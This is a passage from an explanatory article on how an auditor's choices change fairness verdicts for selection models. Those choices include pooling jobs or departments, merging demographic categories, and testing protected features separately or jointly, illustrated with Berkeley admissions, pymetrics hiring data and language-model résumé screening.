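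This happens because the model strongly favours young applicants, and 80% of the men are young but only 20% of the women are. If women had the same age mix as men, their selection rate would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57%, which is 5 points above the men's rate. Their actual age mix lowers it by 24 points, to 33%. Sex and age only need to be related among the applicants for this to happen, and they don't need to interact, since women's lead is the same in both age bands.

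The averaging limit still holds across all four cells, where the rates run from 20% to 65%, a gap of 45 points. It doesn't apply to the within-age comparisons because they never compare young men with older women, the two largest cells and the source of most of the overall difference. "We audited sex and age jointly" can therefore mean a comparison of all cells, which this model fails badly, or a comparison of women and men of the same age, which it passes.

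The auditor's choice of groups also changes who appears to be the victim. Women fare worse in the audit by sex, men fare worse within each age band, and older men fare worst among the four combinations of sex and age. If the employer raised every woman's score in response to the audit by sex, women's lead within each age band would grow and older men would still be selected at a rate of 20%. If it instead selected older applicants at the same rates as young applicants of the same sex, women's overall deficit would become a lead of 5 points.

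### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The most famous case of Simpson's paradox is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined them in a 1975 article in *Science*. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), 12,763 people applied to 101 departments, which admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) finds no record of the lawsuit that textbooks sometimes say these figures prompted, and treats it as a legend.

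Each department made its own admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they analysed, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. Women had applied in larger proportions to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

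The six largest departments show how this works:

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Overall, the impact ratio for women is 0.68. Within departments, only A fails the four-fifths rule, and there men are the less selected group, with a ratio of 0.75.

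In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) compared admission rates as if men and women had applied to the same mix of departments. For each sex, they multiplied the admission rate in each department by that department's share of all applicants, then added up the results. The adjusted rate is 39% for men and 43% for women, so women's 14-point deficit becomes a 4-point lead.

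Almost all of that 4-point lead comes from department A, where women had a 20-point advantage. The small differences in the other five departments nearly cancel out. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that one could argue from the department figures that women were mostly favoured. Outside department A, where only 108 women applied, the table gives that argument little support.

Women's lead also depends on how the auditor weights the departments. It shrinks from 4 points to 0.1 if the weights reflect where women applied instead of where everyone applied. That means that if every department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, women's overall admission rate would have been 30.2% instead of 30.4%. Bhadane and colleagues point out that such averages can also hide bias, because bias against women in one department can offset bias against men in another.

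### When each comparison answers the question

Comparing men and women within each department is the natural way to check whether admissions committees treated women worse than men who applied to the same department. The overall comparison mixes the committees' decisions with the applicants' choices of department, so it can't be used to tell, but it does show whether women who apply to the university are less likely to get a place. At Berkeley they were, and changing how committees chose between men and women would have done almost nothing about it. The university would have had to offer more places in the crowded departments or change who applied where.

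Whether the overall difference is unfair depends on the reason for it. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), which connects fairness metrics with European discrimination law, treats Berkeley as a case of apparent discrimination that may be justified. In the six departments, women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected, a clear disparity. The apparent bias disappears when the paper compares applicants to the same department, a test it calls *conditional demographic parity*.

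That comparison only justifies the disparity if department choice is an acceptable reason for it. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) argues, a causal analysis can separate the effect of department choice from direct discrimination by committees, but it can't determine whether that effect is fair. Bickel and colleagues wrote that socialisation and education steer women toward fields that are more crowded, less well funded and often offer worse job prospects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) cites this passage, which accounts of the paradox often leave out, and concludes that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped women's choices.

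The justification is much weaker in the hiring example, where the strata are age bands. Most women there lose out because they are older, and age is also a protected attribute. Comparing women only with men of the same age shows that the model doesn't disfavour women as such. But if the employer cites this result to defend the overall disparity, it is using its treatment of one protected group to explain the disadvantage of another. It would need to show that preferring young applicants is justified, and the within-age comparison provides no evidence of that.

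Age can still be a reasonable stratum in other settings. Taylor and Mickel (2014), in *Simpson's Paradox*, built a teaching case from the records of a California agency that pays for services to people with developmental disabilities. Students look for ethnic discrimination in the agency's spending, and age is the key variable. If people need more paid support as they get older, spending more on older people isn't discrimination against the young. Comparing ethnic groups without accounting for age would then mix differences in need with differences in treatment.

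### Hidden differences between applicants

Comparing people within a stratum can mislead even when the stratum is an acceptable reason for a difference. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel. He pointed out that a variable missing from the data, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues add the example of skills that matter to a particular department.

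Equal admission rates can hide discrimination. Suppose half of the men who apply to a department are highly qualified, compared with 80% of the women, because less qualified women tend to apply elsewhere. The department admits 60% of highly qualified men, 45% of highly qualified women, and 20% of everyone else. It therefore admits 40% of men and 40% of women, even though it favors highly qualified men over highly qualified women. If highly qualified applicants were instead more common among the men, a department that treated equally qualified people alike could appear to discriminate against women.

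Bhadane and colleagues tested whether the Berkeley data could reveal direct discrimination despite such hidden factors. For each department, their test adds two shares. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all women if that is larger. The second is the share who applied there and were rejected, again using whichever sex's share is larger. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, hidden factors linking department choice and admission can't explain the data, and sex must have affected decisions directly. The test assumes that nothing hidden influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables, and that selection into the dataset doesn't distort the results.

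The researchers applied the test to the six largest departments and found no violation in a million simulated draws that allowed for uncertainty in the data. They conclude that this doesn't prove fairness and that the available data can't settle the question.

The test could not have found discrimination in these departments, because applicants were spread over too many of them for any pattern of decisions to push a sum above 1. Department C has the highest sum, 0.32, because 11% of all women applied there and were admitted and 21% applied there and were rejected. If department C had admitted every woman and rejected every man, its sum would still have been only 0.44, and no other department could have reached that figure. To find out whether committees treated similar applicants alike, an auditor would need information such as applicants' grades and test scores.

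## How pooling jobs or merging categories changes the verdict

Berkeley's overall admission rates combined the decisions of 101 departments. A company that screens job applicants for many employers can combine decisions for far more jobs, and its auditor has to choose whether to compare groups across all the jobs or within each one. The auditor also has to decide how finely to divide each attribute, for example whether "Asian" is one group or several. Both choices are part of the audit unit, and either can reverse a verdict even if the audit covers only race.

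Pooling jobs can hide a disparity in one of them by diluting it. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for ten jobs, each with 100 black and 100 white applicants. It recommends 60% of both groups in nine jobs, but 60% of white and 30% of black applicants in the tenth. The pooled rates are 60% for white applicants and 57% for black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.95, while the ratio in the tenth job is 0.5.

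Disparities in different jobs can also cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Conversely, a vendor can fail a pooled audit even though every job passes on its own, if one group applies mostly for jobs with low recommendation rates (an instance of Simpson's paradox).

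### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records obtained from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject anyone the model doesn't recommend, so the selection rate here is the share of applications that receive a recommendation.

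Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of black applicants. Black applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

The verdict changed when Bommasani and colleagues compared groups within each position. They found adverse impact against black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62%). Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these 82 positions, 25.87% of their total. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact (5.32%), and those 47 received 14.74% of the applications Asian applicants sent.

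The 26% is a share of applications from black applicants, although Stanford HAI's account of the study describes it as a share of the applicants. The share of black applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.70%. The 10.62% is a share of the positions tested, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data for a test on black applicants.

If black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended, or about 29 more in every 100. For Asian applicants, the shortfall is 29,320 applications, or 25 in every 100.

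Dilution is enough to explain why the pooled audit passes. A shortfall of 11,513 equals 7.4 percentage points when spread over the roughly 155,000 applications from black applicants. If the black selection rate were 7.4 points below the white rate of 58.3%, the impact ratio would still be 0.87. The actual pooled gap is only 5.8 points. Black applicants may have offset part of the shortfall by doing better than white applicants in other positions, or by applying more often to positions where most applicants were recommended. Part of the difference may also arise because the most selected group in a flagged position was typically, but not always, white.

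### Testing each position

Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference had to be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance. They measured significance with this formula:

z = (highest group's rate − group's rate) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here *p* is the two groups' combined selection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

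Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 white and 44 of 100 black applicants for a position. The ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.26, so the position fails. With 25 applicants in each group and the same rates, z falls to 1.13 and the position passes. A position with 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 50% also passes because its ratio is 0.83, although the difference is certainly not due to chance.

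Running hundreds of tests also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if all were fair. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests' p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 772 tests, the limit for the hundredth p-value is 100/772 × 0.05, or about 0.0065. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that test and all earlier ones as significant. On average, this keeps false alarms to at most 5% of the significant results.

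| Group | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes most of the evidence of adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, but more than half of the positions flagged for black and Asian applicants remain flagged. It suits a survey of a whole vendor, which involves hundreds of tests. A regulator investigating one position runs only one test, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement.

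The flagged positions were also unusually large, averaging 488 applications from black applicants, compared with at most about 166 in the other positions tested. Large positions may treat black applicants worse, but the test also detects a disparity more easily when there are more applicants. The 25.87% figure therefore depends partly on which positions had enough applicants for the test to detect a disparity.

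For the same reason, a per-position audit can clear a vendor that a pooled audit would fail. Suppose 100 positions each have 25 black and 25 white applicants, and 44% of the black applicants and 60% of the white applicants are selected for each. The difference is not statistically significant for any single position. Pooling the positions leaves the ratio of selection rates at 0.73 but raises z to 11.3, so the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

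### Grouping positions by occupation

An auditor could compromise by grouping similar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues sorted positions into the broad occupation groups of the US government's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and these are their results for black applicants:

| Occupation group | Positions tested | Reported impact ratio | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
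| Management | 34 | 0.873 | 14.7% |
| Business and financial | 115 | 0.834 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.809 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.646 | 25.0% |
| Legal | 11 | 0.821 | 18.2% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.937 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative | 41 | 0.828 | 7.3% |
| Other occupations | 26 | 0.843 | 0.0% |
| No occupation code | 425 | 0.838 | 10.4% |
| All | 772 | 0.839 | 10.6% |

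Only architecture and engineering has a ratio below 0.8. The researchers conclude that combining positions by occupation is enough to hide the adverse impact, except for black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. In legal jobs, for example, the ratio is 0.821 although 2 of the 11 positions fail.

However, these ratios appear to be averages of the ratios for individual positions, not ratios calculated from pooled applicants. The study's table lists a ratio of 0.839 for black applicants across all positions, but the pooled rates give 0.90. It lists 0.962 for white applicants, whose pooled ratio would be 1 because they have the highest pooled rate.

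Averaging ratios across jobs and pooling the jobs can give different results when the jobs have opposite disparities. If one job selects 60% of white and 40% of black applicants and another does the reverse, with equal numbers of applicants throughout, each group has a ratio of 1 in one job and 0.67 in the other. Averaging the ratios gives 0.83 for both groups, while pooling the jobs gives 1. Weighting the occupation figures for black applicants by number of positions gives an average of 0.843, close to but not equal to the reported 0.839, so the researchers may have weighted positions differently.

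An auditor who pooled the applicants within each occupation might therefore get different results from the table, and could miss even more. The exception for architecture and engineering is also fragile, since it depends on 8 positions for black applicants and 10 for Asian applicants. More than half of the 772 positions have no occupation code.

### The dispute over the pymetrics result

Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that the new study disputes the question the vendor answered, not its arithmetic. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to his request for comment. The study is still open to several objections.

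About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to be underestimates, because they could not count affected applicants who didn't report a race or test positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported one. This argument is good for the number of people affected but weaker for the share of positions, because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data, and those that allow it may differ from those that don't. The rate of adverse impact in the untested positions could be higher or lower than 10.62%.

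The applicants may also differ in how well they suit the job. The researchers had no independent measure of how well they would have done it, so they can't tell whether a gap reflects suitability or a flaw in the model. They argue that adverse impact alone is enough to start an investigation, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove an employer broke the law. Bana suggested to HR Dive that employers let a random set of applicants past the first stage and see how they perform, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

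Differences between applicants might also explain how the disparities arose despite the company's efforts to prevent them. The company tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that seven models were trained with limits on adverse impact. But a model can meet such a limit for the people in its training data and still violate it for the applicants for a particular job.

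A final objection, from Bommasani and colleagues, is that the federal guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer, so an auditor should test each position separately. A black applicant for a finance job gains nothing from a model that readily advances applicants for warehouse work at another company. The pooled rate is still useful to someone who wants to know whether the vendor's products as a whole advance black applicants at a lower rate. Pymetrics's products did, by 5.8 percentage points, though the gap was not large enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

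Neither unit corresponds to a single model. The data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, and different companies share 42 of the models. When several positions use the same model, a per-position audit tests that model repeatedly on small samples. Pooling applicants by model would estimate the model's behaviour more reliably, but it could hide a failure among one employer's applicants.

### Résumés that language models write and score

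In the pymetrics data, people chose where to apply, so the pooled rates mix the models' decisions with applicants' choices. An experiment can avoid this by randomly assigning applicants' sex within each occupation. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 16, 2026, did this with language models that write and screen résumés. Elass (2024) preregistered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, with models told that the job seeker was a woman, told that the job seeker was a man, or not told the person's sex.

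Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to produce 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model in each occupation. The models then scored the candidates and recommended salaries.

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, these differences nearly cancelled out. Because sex was assigned at random, women applying for different jobs can't explain this.

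The near-zero average also depends on the mix of occupations. An employer that hires mostly electricians, or mostly nurses, could find a clear gap using the same models. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says the cancellation explains why earlier studies disagreed. He recommends auditing each occupation separately.

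Studies can also disagree because the models behave differently. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman for each of 332,044 real job postings. Most models favoured men overall, but women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in female-associated ones. Pooling the jobs would reveal a bias but hide that it changes direction. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that models tended to prefer female candidates across 70 professions, so pooling those professions would hide little about the direction of the bias.

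The score differences in the PNAS study are small, but they matter more when an employer uses a cut-off, because many candidates may score close to it. In a simulated first screening, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in the occupations with the fewest women. That gap fails the four-fifths rule only if fewer than 24% of men pass, since 4.8 is one-fifth of 24. Auditing each occupation separately would reveal the gap but might not change a verdict based on that rule.

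The choice of metric also matters, because the differences in recommended salary did not cancel out when jobs were pooled. When given a candidate's sex, the models recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower on average for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially wide pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. A pooled audit of these models would find a disparity in salaries but almost none in scores.

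Pooling models can also hide differences between them. When the researchers indicated sex only through a first name, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite.

A remedy aimed at the average gap would not fix gaps that run in opposite directions. When the researchers told the models to favour women, women's scores rose by more than 20% whatever the occupation, according to SMC España. This turns a small disadvantage in male-dominated work into a large advantage, and widens the lead women already have in other occupations. Asking the models to be neutral changed very little.

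Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that these were controlled experiments in English and did not follow real recruitment. They show how the models respond to invented candidates, but not how many women lose interviews.

### Merging categories of people

An auditor can also pool people who differ in the attribute under examination. "Non-white" combines several racial groups, and "over 40" combines 41-year-olds with 70-year-olds. As with cells, merging groups can narrow the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates but cannot widen it.

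In the pymetrics results, adverse impact was about twice as common for black applicants as for Asian applicants, and rare for Hispanic applicants. An audit that compared only white and non-white applicants would hide these differences, and its result would depend mostly on Asian applicants, who sent about five times as many applications as black applicants.

A small group can disappear completely in such a comparison. Suppose a merged category contains one group that makes up a share *s* of its members, and the model selects everyone else in the category at the same rate as white applicants. If *r* is the small group's own impact ratio, then

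impact ratio of merged category = 1 − s(1 − r)

If the model rejects everyone in the small group, *r* is 0 and the merged ratio is 1 − *s*, which is at least 0.8 as long as the group makes up no more than a fifth of the category. Black applicants sent about one-sixth of the combined applications from black and Asian people in the pymetrics data. With that mix, a model could reject every black applicant, and the merged category would still pass with a ratio of 0.83.

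Merging can also lower the standard for other groups. If a model selects 70% of one white group and 50% of another of the same size, the combined white rate is 60%. A black selection rate of 50% then passes with a ratio of 0.83. If the auditor separates the two white groups, the highest rate becomes 70% and the ratio for black applicants drops to 0.71, which fails.

Even the separate racial categories at pymetrics are broad. They follow US government definitions, but many applicants lived elsewhere, including at least 6.56% in India. "Asian" can therefore include both applicants in India and Asian Americans, who may be seeking very different jobs. The pooled rate of 53.3% doesn't show whether the models recommend the two groups equally often.

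However, finer categories can make a disparity harder to confirm. In the earlier example, 44 of 100 black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants were selected, which is a significant difference. If the auditor splits the black applicants into two groups of 50, each with 22 selected, and compares each group with the white applicants, the ratio is still 0.73, but z falls from 2.26 to 1.86. Neither group's difference is now significant, although the selection decisions are the same.

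The number of categories also affects the burden of treating groups equally. Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, assigned residents of part of Los Angeles to 78 school district offices so that each office served the same proportion of each of seven demographic groups. This requirement considerably increased travel costs for every group, including disadvantaged ones, and using fewer groups reduced those costs for all of them. An organisation that must meet a fairness target may therefore have a practical reason to prefer broad categories, even if they hide differences that an auditor would want to see.

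## Changing protected features one at a time or together

Most of the reversals so far came from comparing groups of different people. An auditor can instead edit one person's record and rerun the model. Here too, the conclusion can reverse depending on whether the auditor changes protected features separately or together.

### Three simple rules

Suppose several applicants differ only in sex and age. These are three rules that a model might follow when it decides whom to interview:

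| Rule | Man under 50 | Woman under 50 | Man 50 or over | Woman 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only older women | Interview | Interview | Interview | Reject |
| Reject all women and all older people | Interview | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Reject younger women and older men | Interview | Reject | Reject | Interview |

If the model rejects only women aged 50 or over, a man under 50 gets an interview. He would still get one if an auditor changed only his sex or only his age, but the model would reject him if the auditor changed both. An auditor who tested this man by changing one feature at a time would report that neither sex nor age matters.

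Changing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination when a model rejects all women and everyone aged 50 or over. Suppose the auditor starts with the record of a woman over 50. If the auditor changes only her sex, the model still rejects her because of her age, and if the auditor changes only her age to under 50, the model still rejects her because of her sex. She gets an interview only when the auditor changes both.

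A model that rejects younger women and older men creates the opposite problem. If an auditor starts with a younger man, changing only his gender or only his age leads to a rejection, but changing both gives an older woman, who gets an interview. An auditor who tried only the joint change would find no effect.

Testing more people helps in some of these cases. When the model rejects only older women, changing sex or age alone has no effect for younger men, but at least one of those changes alters the result for everyone else. When it rejects all women and all older people, the only people unaffected by either single change are older women. But when it rejects younger women and older men, changing both features never alters anyone's result, however many people the auditor tests. This rule has the same pattern as Kearns and colleagues' example of cancellation between groups.

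An auditor who changes one protected feature at a time would find every effect by starting from a record of each combination of those features, with all other details fixed. For example, the auditor can turn a younger man into an older woman by changing sex and then age. If the results for the younger man and the older woman differ, the result must change at one of those two steps. But the second step starts from a younger woman, so an auditor who makes single changes only to the original record never tests that step.

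Testing every combination of features takes more model runs than changing one feature at a time. With 2 sexes, 5 racial groups and 4 age bands, each person has 8 alternative records that differ in exactly one feature and 39 that differ in at least one. With ten yes-or-no features, the numbers are 10 and 1,023.

An auditor who has all these results could report the largest difference between any two. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, from December 2025, instead counts the distinct levels that one person's results fall into when only protected features change. Suppose a model scores the same person 80 as a younger man, 60 as a younger woman, 40 as an older man and 20 as an older woman. The largest difference is 60 points, and there are four levels. If the person scored 20 as an older woman and 80 in the other three cases, the largest difference would still be 60 points, but with only two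 levels.

The number of levels an auditor finds also depends on which features change together. Starting from the younger man, changing one feature at a time produces scores of 80, 60 and 40, and the score of 20 appears only when both features change. The number also depends on how far apart two scores must be to count as distinct. Counting levels is most useful for scores, prices or loan amounts, since a yes-or-no decision has at most two levels.

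### Scoring the influence of a feature or a set

An auditor can edit a record to see whether a model's result changes. An influence score measures how much a feature contributes to the model's results, and the auditor can calculate it for each protected feature separately or for several together.

To compute *permutation importance*, the auditor shuffles the values in one column, such as sex, at random among the applicants and runs the model again. The score is often the resulting loss of accuracy, but here it is the share of decisions that change. To score sex and age as a set, the auditor shuffles the two columns together, so that each applicant receives both values from the same person.

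These examples assume that the four combinations of sex and age are equally common. For the model that rejects only older women, shuffling sex changes 25% of decisions, because sex matters only for the older half of applicants and half of them are assigned the other sex. Shuffling age also changes 25%. Shuffling both as a set changes 37.5%, which is less than the 50% sum of the separate scores. For the model that rejects younger women and older men, shuffling either feature alone changes 50% of decisions, as does shuffling both as a set.

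Features can each score zero when tested separately, even if together they strongly affect the model's decisions. Suppose an employer's data record the same information in three columns: sex, title and pronoun. The model rejects anyone whom at least two of these columns identify as a woman. Shuffling one column changes no decisions, because the other two still agree. If half of the applicants are women, shuffling all three columns together changes half of the decisions.

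*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one by one, and averaging the model's output over the possible values of those not yet revealed. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is revealed, taken over every possible order:

S(c) = sum over B of [ |B|! × (n − |B| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(B and c) − g(B) ]

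Here *c* is the feature, B is a set of features revealed before *c*, |B| is the size of B, and *n* is the total number of features. The function *g* gives the model's average output when only certain features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in B come before *c*.

Under the rule that rejects younger women and older men, half of all applicants get an interview. Learning only that an applicant is a man leaves the chance of an interview at 50%, and so does learning only that the applicant is under 50. Learning both raises it to 100%. Whichever feature is revealed second is credited with the whole 50-point increase, so each feature gets 25 points when averaged over the two orders. Scoring each feature alone would give both of them 0.

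The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. An auditor might therefore measure the effect of a set of features by adding their values, but opposite effects can cancel. If being a woman lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and being over 50 raises it by 10, the total is 0 even though the model uses both features.

Adding the values can also give a different answer from treating the set as one feature. Suppose 30 points of a score appear only once sex, age and working hours are all known. Each feature is added last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 10 points, and sex and age together get 20. If the auditor merges sex and age into one feature, only two features share the 30 points, and the merged feature gets 15.

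### Influence through other features

A protected feature can also have a low score because other columns carry much of the same information. *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly* (Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri, 2022) looks for bias in the data without training a model. Its measure draws on rough set theory, which deals with cases that the recorded features can't sort cleanly into classes. These cases form the *boundary region* of a class. In the fuzzy version, a person can belong to this region to some degree.

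Suppose a man and a woman have the same income, job and savings, and only the man got a loan. Without the column for sex, their records look identical, so both are in the boundary region. Adding the column separates them, and the region shrinks. A large change suggests that past decisions depended on sex. But if another column already gives the applicant's title (Mr or Ms), adding sex may change nothing. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri therefore also consider correlations between protected and unprotected features. They set out four scenarios for experts to assess before deciding how to deal with bias.

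Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to examine this concern in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. They trained a model on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, and applied SHAP, a common method for approximating Shapley values. Across the dataset, the applicant's checking account had an importance of 0.093, compared with 0.015 for gender, 0.013 for age and 0.003 for being a foreign worker. The three protected features add up to 0.031, a third of the checking account's importance.

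The researchers then built a network that weights the link between each pair of features by how strongly they are associated in the data. The link between age and length of employment, for instance, has a weight of 0.37. Each feature started with its SHAP value for one applicant, and these values spread repeatedly through the network. For an applicant whom the model classed as a bad credit risk, age had the lowest SHAP value of all the features but ended with a moderate one.

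A similar change occurred in Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. For one person, SHAP ranked sex among the least important features, but sex ranked second after the SHAP values had spread. Sex has an association of 0.65 with the relationship column, whose categories include "husband" and "wife".

These results show that other features could stand in for age or sex, so low scores for protected features are not enough to conclude that a model is fair. However, the results don't show that the model treated these applicants unfairly. The links measure associations in the data and are never negative, so a protected feature tends to gain value whenever it is associated with something the model uses. The network results also come from only two randomly chosen people in each dataset.

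Grau and colleagues found more bias by age than by gender in German Credit, whereas two earlier studies, including Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri's, had found the reverse. Grau and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of a clustering algorithm to divide age into groups, while the earlier studies analysed each protected feature as a whole. They warn that a malicious decision-maker could pick whichever method justifies a biased decision. But the methods also differed in other ways, such as the network's starting values, so the grouping may not be the only cause.

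### Comparing a person with similar people

An auditor can also compare someone with similar real people instead of edited copies. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) selects the people whose records are closest to a given person's and, among them, compares the success rate of the protected group with that of everyone else. If 30% of the protected group and 70% of the others succeed, the simplest version of the method treats the gap as an argument of strength 0.4 that the group is disadvantaged.

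Counterarguments weaken this claim if the neighbourhood is small, consists mostly of one group or leaves out people who fall between those included. The method then combines the arguments from neighbourhoods of different sizes. An auditor can see which comparison led to the conclusion and dispute it.

To test the method, the researchers wrote a model that rejects all black women in a census dataset. They compared their method with a 2024 method by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, which looks for bias against individual features. The older method had an accuracy of 0.00 with 50, 100 or 200 neighbours. The new method had an accuracy of 0.96 with 50 neighbours and 1.00 with 100 or 200. On a model that rejects all women, the two methods did equally well.

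A method that never reports bias should still be right about people whom the model treats fairly, so an accuracy of zero suggests that this test measured accuracy only on black women. If so, the test shows that the new method can detect bias against a combination of protected features, but not how often it would wrongly report bias against other people.

Ayoobi and colleagues also trained a model on the COMPAS records, for which there is no list of correct answers. In a sample of 1,000 people, their method found bias against 77 black defendants, compared with 2 for the older method. For Hispanic defendants, their method found fewer cases than the older one, 13 compared with 26.

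### Swapping one or two words in a text

An auditor testing a language model can change the words that describe a person. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) automates this for words about race, gender and bodies, using a dictionary of word pairs drawn from 150,000 annotated social media posts. The program searches a text for words about two attributes and creates three new versions, one with the first word changed, one with the second changed, and one with both changed.

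HInter then compares the parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words in the original and edited texts, and discards edits that don't match. This removed 97.58% of the edits, or about 129 million of 132 million. The researchers also ran the discarded edits on 16 models, where these edits would have added 7.6 million apparent errors to the 0.8 million from valid ones.

Finally, the program runs the language model on the original and the remaining edits. If changing both words changes the output, the program counts an intersectional error. The error is *hidden* if changing either word alone has no effect. For example, if a model rejects only older women, it still accepts a younger man when either his age or his gender is changed, but rejects him when both are. GPT-3.5 made a hidden error on a film review whose sentiment it had judged negative. It gave the same answer when only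 "British" became "Pakistani" or only "people" became "trans women", but judged the review positive when both words changed.

Across all models, 14.61% of the two-word edits changed the output, and 16.62% of these errors were hidden, which is about 2.4% of all two-word edits.

In a separate count, Souani and colleagues measured how many errors each kind of test missed. Of the 336,348 two-word edits that changed the output, 57,160 (17.0%) had no corresponding error when only one word changed. Of the 70,630 single-word edits that changed the output, 11,705 (16.6%) had no corresponding error when two words changed. Each kind of test therefore missed about one in six of the errors that the other found. Souani and colleagues conclude that single-attribute testing misses about five times as many errors as two-attribute testing, but there were also nearly five times as many two-word errors to miss,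 because words can combine in so many ways.

A changed output isn't always evidence of bias, either. The film review became positive after the edits, which doesn't obviously harm anyone. In another of the study's examples, the program replaced "cute" with "manly" where the word described a film, not a person.

The task also affects how often outputs change. When GPT-3.5 assigned topics to European Union laws from a list of 100, 91% of the two-word edits changed its answer. Only 0.49% of those errors were hidden, since a model that changes its answer after almost any edit will usually do so after a single-word edit too. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged film reviews, 5.43% of the two-word edits changed their answers, and 28.13% of those errors were hidden.

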